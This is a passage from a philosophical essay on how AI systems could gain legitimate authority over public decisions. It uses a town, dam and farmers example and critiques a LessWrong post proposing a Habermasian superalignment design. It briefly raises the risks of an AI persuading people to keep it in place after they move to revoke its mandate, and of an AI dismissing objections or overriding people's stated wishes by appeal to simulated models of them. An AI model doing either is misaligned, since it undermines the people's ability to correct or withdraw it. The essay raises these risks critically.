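| An AI that justifies itself to simulated people | Mostly models of the people affected | The designers and the AI | Anyone whose model accepts what the person rejects |

Suppose the town lets an AI address its meeting. The AI predicts that the ten farmers would accept the new land after working it for a season, but only their actual answer counts. The prediction alone gives them no reason to accept the land now, and they might well find it insulting. But if the AI also presents the soil tests behind its prediction, the farmers can have the soil tested again, or say that the AI has left out the graves in the valley.

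This use also suits what current models can do. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to bring out arguments and perspectives rather than to replace a public. An argument that a model generates may be worth hearing even if no real farmer would have made it. The main danger is that people defer to the AI or that it persuades them. The town could limit how much it writes, check its claims, and let the farmers consult their own AI. Advice does not solve the problem of urgency, and the people at the meeting would still have to decide for infants and future generations.

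A public mandate gives the AI more power. People would first discuss which decisions it may make, whose wishes it should count and what "better informed" means. The AI would then act on its predictions until people withdrew its authority. For example, patients might let a hospital's AI predict who would rather not hear a fatal diagnosis, but require it to tell anyone who asks. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation* makes a related argument about software that helps clinicians make decisions. It argues that dialogue among those affected should settle what to do, and that this protects them against experts who think they know better.

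Unlike a Last Judge, the public could change its mind after seeing how the system behaves, so this option is the most promising of the three for decisions that are too numerous or too fast for meetings. But a patient who agreed to the hospital's rule has not agreed to every prediction made under it, so she can still object that the AI was wrong about what she wants. If a majority grants the mandate, a minority may also be subject to an AI it never accepted.

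The right to revoke the AI's mandate is of little use unless people can exercise it. They need to know what the AI has done and why, so it would have to disclose its reasons, unlike the AI Yudkowsky describes. They need another way to run any hospital it manages when they switch it off. The AI must not persuade them to keep it. And a revocable mandate cannot cover irreversible decisions, such as flooding a valley.

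The post *A Habermasian Framework for AI Superalignment*, on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an AI should make only decisions that it could, in principle, justify to everyone affected in a fair dialogue. The designers would train the AI on procedural rules drawn from discourse ethics instead of fixed moral rules. Several sub-agents with different perspectives would then debate each decision inside the system, while other parts detected manipulation and measured the quality of the arguments.

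This turns "could" in (D) into a design requirement, and it has the same weakness. If a farmer objects to the dam, the AI can answer that her sub-agent accepted it under ideal conditions, which is the claim about her real self that Berlin warned against. The post asks how many sub-agents are needed to represent moral diversity, and how to stop them from reaching a "degenerate consensus". Shao's results suggest that the second problem is serious. A commenter found the proposal too abstract to solve the main problems of AI alignment, and it does read more like a list of components than a design.

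The proposal also gives real people a role. They would deliberate in tiers, roughly as in a federal state, and periodically update the AI's rules. The post leaves open who would authorize the updates. If people could also reject a particular decision after hearing the AI's reasons, the proposal would be close to a revocable mandate, and the internal debate would help prepare better reasons.

The part that detects manipulation would then need special care. People do not always argue in good faith, and a farmer who objects may be holding out for a better price. But an AI that decides which objections are sincere can also decide which to ignore. Before it disregards a farmer's objection, it should have to tell her so and let her answer in front of her neighbours.
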